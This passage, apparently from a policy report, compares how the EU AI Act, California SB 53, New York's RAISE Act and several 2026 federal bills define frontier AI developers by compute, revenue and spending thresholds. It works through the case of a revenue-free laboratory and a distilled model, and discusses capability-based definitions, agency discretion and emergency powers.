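Seven weeks later the two representatives introduced the oversight part as a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The July text removes revenue from the basic definition, so any company that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer. It adds development spending to the criteria for the two higher tiers. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

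| Law or proposal | Compute line | Further test for basic coverage | Test for heavier duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25, rebuttable | None; the Commission can also designate models below the line | None |
| SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 | 10^26 | None | More than $500 million revenue in the previous year |
| Great American AI Act, June draft | 10^26 | More than $50 million revenue in the previous year | More than $500 million revenue in the previous year |
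| FRONTIER Act, July text: large developer | 10^26 | None | Over 36 months, more than $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending |
| FRONTIER Act, July text: very large developer | 10^26 | None | Over 36 months, more than $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | 10^26 | None | None |

In a press release from the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, one supporter argues that the spending test spares smaller innovators needless red tape. The test also changes which established companies face the heavier duties. A firm that earns $600 million a year and spends $300 million a year on AI development counts as large in California but not under the FRONTIER Act, because its spending over three years totals only $900 million.

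The FRONTIER Act would also recalculate its financial tests on the first day of each month, while California's are based on the previous calendar year. A company whose sales rise sharply in January could therefore go almost a year before California's heavier duties apply to it.

Companies could try to influence these figures. The FRONTIER Act counts spending on training, evaluation and security however a company records it in its accounts, which prevents companies from changing the total by relabelling that spending. Its definition of an affiliate is weaker because, read literally, it covers only companies that control one another through an intermediary. A laboratory that a large technology company owns directly might therefore not have to count its parent's revenue. This looks like a drafting error that adding one word would fix.

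Autonomy appears in the bill only in the definition of catastrophic risk. That definition includes cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits with "no meaningful human oversight or intervention", if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Autonomy therefore affects which risks a covered developer must manage, but it does not extend the bill to models below the compute threshold.

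**The December bills.** Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor, and there are now two stronger proposals. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act began as an outline in November, and its three sponsors say in a press release from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office that they are still seeking advice on the legislative text.

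*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares what the three proposals would let the government do. MONITOR would create a licensing system that requires companies to get official approval before releasing an advanced model. SAFE would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. All three would allow the government to block dangerous models.

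A company just above the threshold in SB 53 has to write a report. Under a licensing system, it would need permission to release its model, so it would have a much stronger reason to stay below the threshold.

The SAFE draft would also use measurement in a new way, by letting the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow or how fast they increase the inputs to development. A limit on inputs could use training compute, though developers could still progress through better algorithms. A limit on capabilities would need a measure that is reliable over short periods. On Anthropic's index, the margin of error for one model was wider than nine months of normal progress, so a quarterly limit based on such an index would be very hard to enforce.

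Most of SAFE's measures would take effect only after 18 months. At their growth rate since 2023, METR's time horizons would grow about 18-fold in that time, so a capability level Congress wrote into the bill today could be badly out of date before anyone applied it.

### One laboratory and one distilled model

Suppose a laboratory has raised $3 billion from investors and spent $2 billion of it on AI development in the past three years. It has no revenue and no parent company. It trains a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and offers free access to it in Europe and the United States. Another firm collects the model's answers and trains its own small model on them, using about 10^24 FLOP in total.

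| Law or proposal | What the laboratory owes | What the distilling firm owes |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and security | Documentation and a copyright policy, unless the Commission designates its model |
| California SB 53 | Transparency report; incident reports within 15 days | Nothing |
| New York RAISE Act | Transparency report; incident reports within 72 hours | Nothing |
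| Illinois SB 315 | The same as in New York; no outside audit | Nothing |
| Great American AI Act, June draft | No frontier-developer duties | Nothing |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Transparency report and incident reports; possible emergency orders | Nothing |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Federal evaluation before deployment | Nothing |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release, if its definition covers the model | Depends on the definition |
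| SAFE AI Act draft | Government testing before internal or external use, if its definition covers the model | Depends on the definition |

The laboratory's revenue does not affect its duties in the EU. Its model is at 20 times the compute threshold, so the laboratory must meet the full set of duties unless it can show that the model is well behind the frontier. In the three states, the laboratory is a frontier developer but not a large one, so it must describe the model and report incidents but does not have to publish a safety framework.

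The laboratory would have no duties under the June draft because it earns nothing, and the draft would also suspend state laws on the development of AI models for three years. The Future of Privacy Forum expects this clause to affect laws like those of California, New York and Illinois most. A laboratory with one of the largest known training runs in the world could therefore lose its state duties without gaining any federal ones.

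The July text of the FRONTIER Act restores the basic duties but not the heavier ones. The laboratory has spent twice the $1 billion that the large tier requires, but the bill also requires more than $50 million in revenue, so the laboratory cannot become a large developer while its product is free. It would not have to publish a framework, pay for an annual audit or enter the federal register. Requiring either threshold instead of both would close this gap, but it would also bring in any frontier developer with modest sales and little spending on AI. It would be better to let very high spending qualify a developer by itself.

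Suppose the laboratory then starts charging customers and makes $60 million in sales in 2027. Under the FRONTIER Act, it becomes large at the start of the month after its sales pass $50 million. Under the June draft, it becomes an ordinary frontier developer in January 2028. In California, its status does not change because its sales are still far below $500 million.

The July text would also override parts of state law. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the kind of law the pre-emption clause targets. Hashim and colleagues report that by December none of the three leading bills would displace stronger state laws. If Congress passed one of them, a laboratory might have to apply both the state and federal definitions.

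The distilling firm has almost no duties under any of these laws, even if its model has inherited most of the larger model's dangerous abilities. Only the EU has the power to move the small model into the top class. But someone would have to notice the model first, because a developer below 10^25 FLOP has no duty to notify the Commission. A model with many business customers would attract attention, but one that a few attackers run privately probably would not.

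An American regulator could try to control the small model through rules on the large one. The laboratory has to assess its own model's risks, which might include what other firms can learn from the model's answers. It could limit bulk access or watch for customers who appear to be collecting training data. But this makes the laboratory responsible for preventing distillation, and it may be unable to tell a distiller from an ordinary heavy user. These measures also have no effect once the answers have leaked.

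### Definitions in layers

Legislators can close such gaps by combining several criteria. LawAI discusses five kinds: compute and other technical inputs, capabilities, risk, how well regulators understand a model, and the setting in which people use it. The setting, which includes the number of users, usually gives too little information about a model's risks to be the only criterion.

The criterion based on regulators' understanding has a precedent in chemicals law. Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act, a chemical counts as new if it is not on the Environmental Protection Agency's list, and new chemicals face extra scrutiny. A similar AI law would cover unfamiliar models only until regulators knew what they could do, which would keep the list of covered models short. But a model can still be dangerous once regulators understand it, so the law would need a separate rule to keep covering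 models known to be good at designing pathogens.

LawAI also describes a division of labour in which the legislature writes a broad definition that expresses the purpose of the law, and an agency fills in technical details that it can update more easily. Biden's order had this structure. SB 1047 had a weaker form, because the agency could change the compute threshold but could not add another kind of test.

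The power to change a threshold may not be enough if the measure itself becomes outdated. In the 1990s, American export controls defined a supercomputer by its theoretical speed, in millions of operations per second. Ordinary computers soon reached the threshold, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best. Training compute could also become obsolete as a measure if developers get more of their models' ability from distillation and from computing at the time of use.

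The July text of the FRONTIER Act gives its regulator even less discretion. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would review the thresholds at least every two years but could only raise them. The official would have to consider improvements in algorithms, although these are a reason to lower a compute threshold. As algorithms became more efficient, the Under Secretary could exempt more large models but could not extend coverage to smaller models that had become as capable.

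The restriction assures small developers that an agency will not suddenly extend the law to them. Lowering the threshold is also imprecise, because a much lower one would cover many harmless models along with the few that matter. A power to designate individual models would address the problem more precisely.

An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required the attorney general to report to the legislature if smaller developers, or those well behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk. The attorney general could have proposed a remedy but could not have brought those developers into the definition without a new law. Legislators dropped this provision, and the final act requires only an annual reassessment of its definitions.

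Maldonado, writing for the Center for Data Innovation in August 2026, proposes replacing the compute definition more completely. Congress would direct CAISI to define frontier models by the capabilities that create catastrophic risk, and to update the definition regularly in consultation with industry. This would exclude a mediocre model trained with a huge amount of compute, and it could include a distilled model that was good at cyberattacks. Maldonado argues that covering too many models is also a problem, because it imposes audits and reports on harmless ones and weakens the case for treating any model as exceptional.

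The proposal is strongest for duties that begin at release, when testers can examine the finished model and its developer's method no longer matters. It is weaker for duties that must begin during training, such as protecting a model against theft. It also shares the problems of capability testing, including saturated benchmarks and developers who put too little effort into testing. Industry would help write the definition and would have an incentive to favor tests that its models narrowly avoid triggering.

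A compute threshold and a capability test could therefore trigger different requirements. Passing 10^26 FLOP would trigger notification and security requirements during training, regardless of the model's capabilities. A CAISI test of the finished model would determine audits and limits on release, and would apply to a model of any size that CAISI had reason to suspect. This is close to the European structure and to what Heim and Koessler recommend, except that the capability test could also cover models below the compute threshold.

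### What flexibility costs

Flexible definitions make it harder for a company to know whether the law applies to it. LawAI notes that an unsure company may spend money on duties it does not have, or fail to carry out duties it does have and face a penalty. The uncertainty also harms the public through weaker compliance and more litigation. A developer can quickly check its compute records against a threshold of 10^26 operations, but it could argue for months about whether a model has "high-impact capabilities".

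Updating a definition also takes time. A US agency normally has to publish a proposal, take comments, respond to them and then wait at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. This takes several months to several years, and White House review can lengthen it. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would add a delay of at least 180 days after an agency publishes a new threshold. An agency can skip some steps for good cause, and Congress can set deadlines or shorten the procedure.

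Courts have made agency definitions less secure as well. In 2010 the Department of Energy defined a "small electric motor" as one of between 0.25 and 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower were not small. The court found the law ambiguous and accepted the department's reading as reasonable, under a doctrine called *Chevron* deference. The Supreme Court ended that doctrine with its 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*. A court would now decide for itself which reading was better, unless Congress had given the agency authority to define the term.

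The same could happen to an agency that interpreted "frontier model" to include distilled models. Its decision would be much safer if the statute expressly allowed it to define the term by capability as well as by compute. Congress would also have to guide the agency's use of that authority, because the Supreme Court has become more sceptical of broad delegations on matters of great economic importance. A requirement to cover models that could materially contribute to mass casualties would be clearer guidance than a request to keep up with the frontier.

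Designation also reduces the uncertainty, because a formal decision about a named model is clear even though the criteria in Annex XIII are vague. If duties begin only with that decision, a small developer does not have to guess whether it is already breaking the law, and can plan as an exempt company until the regulator designates its model. The risk of designation could still discourage investors.

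This protection delays action against a model that is dangerous from the day it exists. The regulator has to find the model, test it and justify a decision, and the developer may go on distributing it in the meantime. An emergency power could cover that period. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The first order could last up to 45 days, and the developer would get an expedited hearing.

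But the emergency power applies only to frontier models as the bill defines them, so the Secretary could not use it against the small distilled model. Predictability matters less for a short-term order with a right to a hearing than for a permanent duty to publish reports and pay auditors. Congress could therefore keep the compute threshold for the routine duties and extend the emergency power to any model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk as the bill defines it.
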